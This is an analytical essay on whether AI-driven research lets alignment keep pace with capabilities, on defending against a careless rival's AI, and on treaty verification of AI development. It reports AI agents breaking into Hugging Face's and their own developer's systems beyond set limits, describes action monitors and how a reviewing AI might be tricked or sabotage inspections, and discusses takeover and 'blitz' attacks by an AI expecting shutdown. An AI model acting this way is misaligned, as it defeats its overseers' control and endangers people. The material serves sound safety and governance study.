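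Anthropic's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling. By November, it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, concluded after reading it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Her conclusion is plausible but not certain, because METR's range starts at 1.3, below the twofold threshold.

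A twofold speedup is also much less than the alignment research in the earlier illustration would need. If AI made all 24 months of that research twice as fast, the lab would still need 13 months of extra delay. With a threefold speedup, METR's upper limit, it would need nine months. These calculations assume that alignment research speeds up as much as capabilities research.

### Is safety work speeding up as much?

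Nobody has good data on how well AI systems do alignment research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing measurements, mostly capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. METR's estimate measures how quickly models become more capable, so it doesn't settle the question either.

Capabilities research may well gain more from AI than alignment research will, because its failures are easier to see. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, even if it keeps improving. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in automating research, also wrote that it "cannot assume" that safety will keep pace.

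Alignment and capabilities research use largely the same methods. An agent that can raise a model's score on honesty benchmarks by proposing training methods can do the same with programming benchmarks if somebody changes the target. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol as having helped to train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Competing labs have strong reasons to choose capability as the target.

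In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%, so agents seem to have put proportionally more of their effort into safety than the lab as a whole, though about seven times as much computing power still went to other work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic considers computing power an imperfect measure of research effort, because safety research can take a lot of time without much computation.

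Small differences in how much AI speeds up capabilities and alignment research could matter a lot. If AI doubled the speed of capabilities research but made alignment research only 1.5 times as fast, a lab would complete 25% less alignment work for each step in capability, even though its alignment researchers would get more done each month.

### Are these systems passively safe?

None of the systems above has caused a global catastrophe, but OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems without permission in July. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training as a result. OpenAI says agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure.

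In these incidents, the agents went beyond the limits their developers had set, even though they were weak. The incidents don't show that the agents could have killed large numbers of people or wanted to do harm. An AI could break into a company's computers and still be far from able to build a weapon. The incidents also happened during a test of hacking skills, so they are weaker evidence about an agent whose task is to make a chatbot more honest. But the developers had intended to contain the test, and passive safety is supposed to hold even when containment fails.

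The labs monitor the AI they use for their own research rather than relying on passive safety. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. Anthropic hasn't shown that the blocked actions were dangerous, and a monitor can block harmless ones. A separate system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

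Unlike Yudkowsky's sponge, these agents need monitoring, which makes them closer to his nuclear core. If the monitoring fails, only the agents' limited abilities protect people, and those abilities are growing. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence that it might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in the company's risk framework. OpenAI also warned that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

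An AI that did alignment research without access to the outside world might still be passively safe. But the agents in these experiments were general-purpose models that could write and run code, and Kirgis and colleagues also gave theirs the open web and an email account. Chen and colleagues found, again in a single run, that removing internet access had no detectable effect on their agents' results. Some useful research may therefore need less access than developers usually give. Cutting off the internet would reduce what an agent can reach, but the underlying model would be just as capable if someone copied or reconnected it.

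### What Ngo and Yudkowsky expected in 2021

Ngo and Yudkowsky thought AI might become very good at mathematics before it became dangerous. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, fits that expectation. It uses a language model to propose large numbers of programs, tests them automatically, and builds on the best. It has improved on known results in mathematics and computing. This is close to the shallow but very wide search that Yudkowsky said might be enough for proving theorems.

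They disagreed more about science. Yudkowsky didn't expect a GPT-5 made by enlarging GPT-3 to write correct scientific papers. AI-generated papers have since passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues recount that reviewers for a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference scored one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew the paper by prior agreement. But passing peer review is weak evidence that a paper is good. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process ran again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. The two rejections by expert reviewers suggest that Yudkowsky was right to doubt that AI would soon do original science unaided.

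Ngo was right that AI would be useful for research before it was as capable as the best scientists. His idea of limiting its ability to plan by training it only on short experiments now looks less promising. Chen and colleagues' agents started a fresh session for every attempt, yet they pursued projects for up to 48 hours, and for a week in one experiment, by keeping notes on what they had tried. This shows that a short memory needn't prevent a long project, but it doesn't test Ngo's proposal, because Opus 4.8 had probably learned from longer tasks than he had in mind.

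Ngo also hoped that an AI trained mainly to answer questions would become a good scientist well before it became good at taking over the world. The labs haven't tested that idea, because they instead built agents that write software and operate computers, and trained them heavily on programming, a skill closely related to hacking. Their agents broke into another company's systems in the same summer that Opus 4.8 failed to produce a publishable answer to an open research question.

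## If one lab solves alignment, is the world safe from a careless rival?

A method for aligning AI only makes the systems built with it safe, so a careless rival can still deploy a dangerous one. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* concludes that aligning an AGI would create a lot of value but would not reduce the risk of extinction, because the labs don't seem to be planning a pivotal act. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the leading lab's own system might have caused the catastrophe if it had not been aligned.

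An alignment result could protect people in three ways. Rivals could adopt the method, aligned AIs could defend people against unaligned ones, or the result could persuade governments to stop the rivals. The earlier illustration allowed three months for turning a result into protection, which may be too long. Suppose the leading lab finishes its alignment work on 1 March and a careless rival will deploy a dangerous system on 30 April, 60 days later. The rival's managers want to sell their product first and think people exaggerate the danger, but they aren't malicious.

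### Getting the rival to use the method

Adopting the method would cost the rival computing power, researchers' time and perhaps weeks of delay, and its product might end up less capable. People in the field often call this extra cost the alignment tax. A self-interested rival will pay it if

C < B + p × H

Here C is the cost, B is the commercial benefit of a better-behaved product, p is how much the rival thinks the method lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and H is what the rival itself would lose in one. If B is $1 billion, p is 1% and H is $100 billion, the value of the whole company, the rival would pay up to $2 billion. But a catastrophe could also kill everybody else. If each of 8 billion lives counts for $1 million, removing a 1% chance of losing them is worth $80 trillion. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why AI researcher David Krueger expects companies to undersupply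 safety from existential risk. He calls it a common good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay.

If the rival's managers thought the method lowered the risk by only 0.01%, they would still pay $1.01 billion, almost all of it for a better product. A careless rival is therefore likely to adopt whatever parts of the method help sell its AI. Customers notice when a model lies about having finished a task, but they can't tell whether it would seize power given a real opportunity, so the rival could skip the expensive work that only reduces the risk of a takeover.

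AI could reduce the work of adapting safety measures for other developers. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post about whether aligned AIs could hold off hostile ones, suggests using AI to copy the best safety measures to labs that lag behind, academics and open-source projects. This would help developers who lack staff or expertise, but it would do less for those who don't care about safety.

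The method also has to work on the rival's system. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the comments on his post *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He thinks each way of building AGI has its own alignment problem. He works on systems that learn by planning and receiving rewards, and he finds most research on aligning language models irrelevant to them. The leading labs now build broadly similar language models, so a method from one has a fair chance of working at another, but it might fail on the system of a rival that caught up by inventing something different.

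Even a rival that uses the method properly may not stay safe. If it publishes its model's weights, users can often undo the alignment training, as AISI found. The method may also make an AI obey its owner, which would prevent the AI from rebelling but let the owner order it to take over. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) expects the first AGIs to work this way, because obedience seems easier to build than good values and because people who run AGI projects like power.

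Nearly every developer also has to adopt the method. If 20 developers can build a dangerous system and each independently has a 95% chance of adopting the method, the chance that all 20 adopt it is about 36%.

In the 60-day case the lab has only one rival to convince. Suppose the lab spends ten days writing up the method and checking that publication won't help others build more capable systems, and the rival spends two weeks reproducing the results. That leaves 36 days. If the method is a final stage of training that takes three weeks, the rival finishes 15 days before its planned launch. If the rival has to train a new system from the beginning, which takes two months in the earlier illustration, it finishes on 24 May and has to postpone the launch by more than three weeks. Its managers might accept the delay if the new system would also sell better, but probably not if their only reason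 is a danger they don't believe in.

### Sending good AIs against bad ones

If the rival refuses to use the method, perhaps the lab's aligned AI could protect people from whatever the rival deploys. The best-known supporter of this idea is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes's account of a public debate about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, reports LeCun's argument that good people will use their powerful good AIs to stop bad people from making powerful bad ones. Byrnes answers that there may be no powerful good AIs if nobody knows how to align them. Researchers might even discover and publish a way to build an AI that is indifferent to people before they find a way to build one that would help fight it.

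That answer doesn't apply to the 60-day case, because the lab has solved alignment. The question then is whether the good AI would win. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that in many scenarios it would not, for four reasons:

- **Attack may be easier than defence.** A defender has to protect every important target, and an attacker needs only one that is weak. An AI that doesn't care what it destroys also has more options than one that has to leave the world intact.
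- **People may not trust the good AI.** To search for hidden copies of a hostile AI, for example, it might need access to computers all over the world. Few governments would allow that, especially if the AI belonged to a foreign company.
- **Resources are limited.** Defences cost money and labour, and people have to pay for them before they have seen the attack.
- **Some attacks leave nothing to defend.** If a hostile AGI could do irreversible harm soon after someone switched it on, the defenders would have to prevent anyone from creating it, which goes well beyond guarding against it.

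Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The options he thinks might work are extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. They could hand their defence to friendly AIs that are not corrigible, which people couldn't correct or switch off. Or they could build an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a disaster. He considers all of these unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use an AGI aggressively and partly because small mistakes could be disastrous.

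According to Herd, Byrnes worries most about extremely destructive attacks that come early, before people have strengthened their networks, and above all about attacks that set off a full nuclear war. A society with ten years to prepare could remove many of the weaknesses that an early attack would exploit.

### What if the defenders are much richer?

The strongest opposing case comes from a commenter under *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, who compares the resources of the two sides. An aligned AI that can do AI research and run factories and security forces can expand industry enormously, including into unclaimed parts of space. An unaligned AI that appears later might be as intelligent, but it would face an opponent with vastly more machines, money and energy. Christiano's idea of using up the "free energy" in advance follows similar reasoning.

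The commenter thinks wealth on this scale would overcome the advantage of attack even in the areas where that advantage is greatest. Physical barriers, detectors and sterilisation could block biological weapons completely. A rich defender could find and repair any software flaw before a poor attacker found it. Millions of drones and interceptors could meet each nuclear missile. If physics allowed a weapon with no defence, the larger civilisation would discover it first and could ban it. The commenter concludes that a ban on AGI would be necessary after the first aligned AGI only if that AGI's alignment were seriously incomplete.

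The argument is convincing if the aligned side has had years to grow, but much weaker for the first few months. The defender may find a software flaw before the attacker does, but hospitals and power companies still have to install the fix, and many run old software for years. Air filters and interceptors also take time to build, even for a side with a hundred times as much money.

The essay's author replied that people would probably restrain an AI that was building an industrial empire in space, and that in a democracy the public would have to agree to it. The author added that an AI might become able to take over the world before it could build industry in space. Another commenter suspected that AI would stay "smart enough to kill us, not smart enough to save us" for a long time, perhaps forever.

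Byrnes partly agrees with both sides. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, he separates AIs that help people and do what their supervisors want from AIs that act on their own judgement. He is strongly pessimistic that people could defend themselves with only the first kind. He thinks the problem is "not nearly as dire" if the good AIs are autonomous, because they could invent technology and copy and improve themselves without waiting for approval. He says he is no expert on defence and that reasonable people disagree.

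He also describes a mistake that makes defence look easier than it is. People imagine humans closely supervising everything helper AIs do when they are asked whether those AIs would be safe. If they are asked an hour later whether the same AIs could compete with unsupervised ones, they imagine them working at full machine speed. A helper that waits for a person to approve each step can't work that fast. A strong defence may therefore require giving up much of the control that alignment was supposed to preserve. That would be acceptable if the AIs' own values were good, but the lab might only have learned how to make them obey.

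### One open door

Several imperfect defences can add up to a good one. If an attack has to get through three independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends layering computer security, protection against disease, monitoring of AI systems, and tools that help officials decide quickly.

But an attacker can choose where to attack. If the three layers protect computer networks but only one layer, which stops half of all attempts, protects against engineered diseases, a hostile AI will choose disease and succeed half the time. Adding two more layers to the networks wouldn't change this. The post states as a theorem that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in any one domain that is enough for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, but people disagree about whether any such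 domain exists. The post rates biology as strongly favouring attackers today, though it calls its ratings speculative and leaves the overall balance uncertain.

The law also restricts defenders more than attackers, because an aligned AI has an owner whom a court can punish. A defending AI that worked like a police force could act only in its own country and only after somebody broke a law. One that worked like an army could act abroad but might start a war. But a lawful defender can hire people openly, buy equipment and work with the authorities. The attacker's advantage is probably largest early on, when freedom to break rules matters more than money.

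In the 60-day case, the lab may have a method on 1 March but no powerful aligned system. If training one takes two months, it will be ready on the day the rival deploys, before any defences have been built. If the lab already has the system, it can spend March and April finding flaws in important software and urging companies to fix them. That would help against an AI that starts with few resources and spends months gathering more. It would probably not be enough against what the post calls a "blitz", in which an AI attacks early because it expects its developers to shut it down or delete it.

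Even if the attack is slow, the lab may need the rival's permission to intervene. The rival's managers would probably welcome help if they saw that their AI had escaped, but if they thought it was working normally, the lab would have no legal right to interfere with it until it committed a crime. So defence succeeds if the attack is slow, either the rival notices the escape or the AI breaks a law early, and nothing irreversible happens first.

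### Why the lab might not strike first

If waiting for the attack is too dangerous, the lab could use its AI to destroy the rival's project in March, but Herd thinks it probably wouldn't. He expects AI to improve gradually, so the first aligned AGI won't be able to make nanobots that melt chips. It would have to hack other projects to sabotage them, then monitor the world to stop new ones. That could fail or escalate into nuclear conflict, and company leaders may not have the nerve to try. A government would be more willing, but he thinks its involvement would also raise the risk of nuclear war.

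If nobody acts, more and more owners acquire AGIs that can improve themselves, until one owner tells an AGI to hide, make itself more powerful and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others although all would do better if nobody did. Here the number of players keeps growing and the game is played only once, so nobody can punish a betrayal later. He thinks the first to attack without restraint probably wins.

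One commenter found a contradiction in this. If whoever attacks first can win, a careful lab could attack first, and its win would be a successful pivotal act. If such an act is too difficult for the lab, a hostile AI that attacked first couldn't keep new rivals from appearing either. A reply conceded much of this but said that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so careful people may put it off until somebody worse acts. The reply seems right to me, because an attacker willing to destroy cities has an easier job than a lab that has to stop its rivals without harming anyone. Still, Herd's conclusion depends on attack having a large advantage in general, and another commenter doubted that this was true outside biotechnology.

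Byrnes mainly worries about an AGI that escapes human control. Herd expects developers to succeed in making AGIs follow instructions, but worries about who will give those instructions. He thinks the world might survive for a while if only a handful of governments controlled AGIs, much as it has with nine nuclear powers, but not indefinitely.

A rival government might also strike the leading lab. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* points out that people may not recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive until afterwards, so states that fear permanent subordination may consider attacking early, even with nuclear weapons. An article from the Institute for Law & AI similarly warns that if AGI threatens nuclear deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, whichever country is ahead. It adds that whoever wins the race to AGI will not rule the world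 if deterrence survives.

Such a government would take little comfort in the lab's AI being aligned, because it is aligned with somebody else. The danger depends on whether that government believes what Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, calls the dominance doctrine: that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralise everyone else's defences. The lab's announcement that it had solved alignment might increase the danger, since the lab's own government could use a very powerful AI without fearing a loss of control. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* recommends that states develop AI together, under oversight that each can verify.

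Suppose the lab wipes the rival's computers on 31 March anyway. If the rival has an offline copy, it may lose only days. If it has to spend two months training the system again, it deploys at the end of May, a month late. The lab would have gained time to make its method cheaper or to persuade a government, but it would also have committed a serious crime and given the rival a reason to hide its next project. The sabotage would end well only if no state treated it as an attack and the lab used the delay to achieve something more permanent.

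### Could the result persuade governments?

Governments can order a rival to stop, which a lab can't lawfully do. The commenter who expected rich defenders to win also thought that doubt about misalignment was the main obstacle to strict rules, so if the risk is real, research showing that it is high might be the best way to get them. The essay's author disagreed, having found that people readily believe an AI might not share their goals but struggle to believe it will soon be powerful enough to take over. If so, another experiment showing that a model misbehaves would persuade few people.

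Visible progress should reduce that second doubt, but the commenter pointed out that it also increases the desire to get powerful AI first. That desire had been the stronger influence when they wrote in 2023, after an open letter calling for a pause in AI development had failed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano doubts that a strong consensus about catastrophically risky systems will form until those systems already pose a significant risk each year.

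A finished alignment method, unlike a warning, would give governments a safe alternative to offer. They could require developers to use the method instead of forbidding them to build AGI. They would have to enforce this rule almost as widely as a ban, but a rival would lose much less by obeying it. In the 1980s, the prospect of substitutes similarly made it easier for governments to agree to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

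The same result could have the opposite effect. Officials might conclude that the danger was over because one company had solved alignment, and tell every company to go faster. They might also suspect the lab of using safety as an excuse to shut down a competitor, since the lab would profit from the shutdown. Evidence that outsiders can reproduce would help with the suspicion. For example, testers could train two small models, one with the method and one without, and see which of them tries to disable its monitoring in a staged test. It would still be hard to show that the same difference holds in a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

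Herd thinks the first leaders who talk to a superhuman AGI about world politics may be persuaded of how dangerous the spread of such systems would be. They could then declare a global moratorium, share the benefits of their own AGI so that other governments join, and use it to enforce the agreement with as little force as possible. He presents this as a hope, having found none of the commenters' other solutions workable. The plan requires leaders to trust the AGI's advice, and leaders whose rivals own the AGI have good reason not to.

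In the 60-day case, suppose the lab shows its results to officials in the first week of March, independent testers take three weeks to repeat the main experiment, and ministers take a week to decide. That leaves 25 days to issue an order and make sure the rival obeys it. This is enough time only if officials already know which project to stop and the law already lets them stop it, because passing a new law would usually take longer. If the rival is in another country, the lab's government has to persuade a foreign government in the same 25 days, with evidence from the rival's competitor.

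## Could regulators find and stop a dangerous project in time?

A limited AI would help officials find and stop every dangerous AI project only by supplying whatever they lack, which could be the technical means or the will to act. If they could already do it without AI, it would be a job for governments now and not a weak pivotal act.

MIRI now has a technical governance team that studies how governments could enforce a halt and thinks the means mostly exist. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They think that if governments adopted it today, it could prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But they say governments don't yet have the will to adopt it.

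### What a limited AI could add

A limited AI would be most useful where one side has to inspect something the other side wants to keep secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. In one, an AI reads all the code and experiment logs at a lab and tells inspectors only whether anything breaks the rules. Governments could limit what the AI passes on, but they can't make a human inspector forget a rival's code.

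Inspectors would have to confirm that the review happens every time. Scher also warns that somebody might trick the reviewing AI, or that the AI might sabotage the review. Even an AI far too weak to endanger anyone could be a bad inspector, since a government breaking the rules would have a strong motive to corrupt it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that two governments could use an AI they both trust to test each other's models and report only the results. They also consider designing AI systems to refuse work that would violate an international agreement. If AIs were doing most of the research, a secret project would then need AIs willing to break the rules. They think developers could probably build this into current systems after a few years of work, but that it may be extremely difficult for more capable systems,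 where the problem becomes much like alignment in general.

AI can also search for hidden sites. An automated classifier built by researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. A better classifier might detect somewhat smaller sites, but no classifier can pick out a building that looks like its neighbours.

*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* mentions a mixed option, in which governments enforce hardware limits with help from aligned AIs. The essay describes this as similar to a pivotal act but probably legal. This is the closest the proposals for regulation come to a weak pivotal act. However, people could also do what each of these tools does, with more labour or greater political difficulty.

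### From the chip factory to the order to stop

Nearly all monitoring proposals rely on tracking chips, because the most advanced models need thousands of them and software leaves few physical traces. New chips are fairly easy to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print them. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at a handful of factories and follow them to the data centres that buy them.

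Officials would also have to find the existing chips. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up a registry of chips and their owners in less than a year. Inspectors could begin visiting declared data centres immediately if governments let them in. Secure chips that report their own location are at least two years away, and replacing most of the old chips would then take more than another year.

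Under the draft treaty, developers would next have to report large training runs. Before starting a run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, including any repeat of the run that produced DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

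To make secret training impractical, the treaty also bans anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inspectors also need to know what declared chips have been doing, since a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one training a harmless model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out:

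1. At random moments, each chip pauses and stores a short digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check for tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. The owner shows which recorded run produced each fingerprint, and the inspectors test whether that record is genuine.

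If an owner hides a training run, no honest record will match the fingerprints stored on its chips. Inspectors need to find only one of these chips to expose the run, so they can check a small sample. Suppose a secret run uses 10²⁵ FLOP over 30 days, which takes about 1,290 chips three times as fast as an H100. If the world has 10 million chips, and 95% of those in the secret run have stored a fingerprint by the end, a random check has about a 1 in 8,200 chance of finding one. The chance that *s* checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/8,200)ˢ, which reaches 90% at about 19,000 checks a month. Shavit estimated that this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

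The world now has about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, so the plan would need roughly twice as many inspectors, which is still affordable. The bigger problem is time, because Shavit's calculation is for catching a run within 30 days of its end. Catching it a tenth of the way through would take about ten times as many checks. The plan also requires hardware security features that many older chips lack.

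Under the draft treaty, a technical body can order a developer to stop if inspectors find a violation, and it can pause a training run that shows worrying abilities. The body's director can also tighten the thresholds immediately for 30 days. But the treaty's governing council must approve surprise inspections by consensus. The council at first includes only the United States and China, so either country could refuse a surprise inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, whose work the treaty permits and supports.

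Stopping a project abroad is the slowest step. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions and, if these failed, let countries disrupt the project by other means. Sanctions alone can take too long. The UN Security Council first imposed them on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and the agreement limiting the programme came in July 2015.

The table combines published estimates with historical examples. The time for issuing an order is a guess.

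| Step | Time to prepare | Time in a particular case |
|---|---|---|
| Track chips | Less than a year for a registry | None, if the registry is up to date |
| Report a large run | However long the law or treaty takes | None, if developers must report before starting |
| Inspect a suspected site | Possible now, with permission to enter | About nine days under the chemical weapons treaty's rules |
| Order the project to stop | However long the law or treaty takes | Perhaps two weeks |
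| Enforce the order abroad | Years, without an existing agreement | Months to years |

The nine days come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The host country must receive at least 12 hours' notice, can delay access for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive, and must then allow them up to 84 hours inside. Scher notes that no country has ever used this right, so nobody knows how well it would work against a government that was hiding something.

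Suppose a careless rival trains a dangerous system with 10,000 H100s and needs 10²⁶ FLOP. At full speed, the run takes 117 days, about as long as the four-month average lag of open-weight models. If the law requires approval, an honest rival never starts. If the rival hides the run and an employee reports it on day 60, inspectors finish by day 69 and officials issue an order by day 83, 34 days before the run would end. If the host country refuses to let the inspectors in, the run will almost certainly finish.

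Regulators would have to stop a dangerous project before training ends, because a finished model is easy to copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains that a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to other countries that no copies remained. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection could copy in 13 minutes. A model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train may also run on only a few. Officials who had planned to watch a few large data centres would then have to watch anyone with a small cluster. If the model could also spread by itself, the options would be desperate. Barnett cites a RAND report that explores shutting down the internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere.

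### How small a project can inspectors find?

A regime that monitors every declared chip still fails if somebody has enough undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the hardest part of enforcement. The table gives their estimates of what a site of each size looks like from outside. The last column shows how long the site would take to perform 10²⁶ FLOP with every chip running at full speed.

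| H100s or equivalent | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers beside an unusually small building | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 32 years |

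Satellites can find most undisguised sites with 10,000 chips. Electricity records help somewhat, but many factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 megawatts around the clock, as a site of that size does. A site drawing 0.1 megawatts looks like millions of ordinary commercial customers. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

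Deliberately hiding a site can make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They think officials could trace most of the world's unattributed chips with more work, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough and very high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

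*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden rooms in known data centres and studying suppliers' records, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. According to the paper, though, inspectors would struggle to find a well-guarded underwater site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) is more reassuring, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is very hard underwater. Detection is most likely during construction, when the builders need one of the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and one of the ships that lay power cables.

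A secret project may be most vulnerable to exposure by the people who work on it. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator's whistleblower scheme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. A project with 10,000 chips needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might report it. Smaller projects employ fewer people, so they are also harder to detect through informants.

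### A threshold that loses its meaning

A threshold measured in FLOP becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with the same amount of computation. If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and training becomes three times as efficient each year, it will need 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP next year, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ if efficiency improves sixfold. A law that covers only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would miss training runs of either size.

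Estimates of the actual rate vary widely. Scher and colleagues use threefold a year, based on past trends. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The estimates may differ partly because researchers have to decide which models count as equally capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its own estimates by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less computation.

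| Improvement per year | FLOP needed after four months | FLOP needed after one year | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years |
| 60× | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 years |

At the lower rates, a threshold set with a reasonable margin would remain adequate over a four-month interval, but not over the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

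Greater efficiency also makes projects easier to hide. In the earlier table, a site with 1,000 chips needed 3.2 years to train the dangerous system. If efficiency tripled each year, the same site would need only about 130 days after two years, and it would look like a hospital from above. Random inspections would also need three times as many inspectors each year. Shavit's figure of 232 would rise to about 700 after one year and 2,100 after two, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

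Governments could set the threshold very low from the start, but the proposals disagree about how low. The four proposals with an outright ban that Koopmanschap and Barten list set limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that difference equals more than six years of progress. A lower limit leaves more room for these improvements, but it bans more harmless models and gives companies more reason to oppose it.

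The alternative is to slow the improvement itself, which is why MIRI's treaty also restricts research. Monitoring chips won't achieve this, because much of the research needs few of them. Scher reports that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. He is more hopeful about monitoring people, since probably only tens of thousands could contribute much to the most advanced research.

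Scher guesses that a ban with real penalties would cut research on advanced AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a tenfold gain in efficiency that now takes 2.1 years would take 21 years or more, and the threshold would stay useful for a generation. The estimate also assumes that people do the research. AI systems that could do it would be easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, so the treaty aims to stop development before such systems exist.

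### What the law allows now

No government has a regime like MIRI's. The laws that cover advanced AI mostly require developers to describe their safety measures and report problems.

| Place | When the rules apply | What officials learn | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Enforcement since August 2026 | Notice of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Demand changes, impose fines, and keep a model off the European market |
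| California | Since January 2026 | Safety plans, summaries of risk assessments, and incidents within 15 days | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | From January 2027 | Safety plans, and incidents within 72 hours | Seek fines |
| Illinois | Audits from 2028 | Whether developers pass the audits | Act on what the audits find |
| United Kingdom | No specific law on advanced models | What labs agree to share with AISI | Advise and publish |
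| China | Since August 2023 | A security assessment before certain public releases | Refuse to allow the release |

The European Union comes closest to having a regulator that could act in time. Under its AI Act, a developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Officials may therefore hear about a dangerous system while it is still in training. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to test a model itself, require safety measures, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It is too early to know how fast the Commission would use these powers against a developer who resisted.

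The European Commission can stop a company from selling a model in Europe, but it has no clear power to stop the company from training one in Texas or using it privately there. Recalling an open-weight model would also achieve little once thousands of people had downloaded it.

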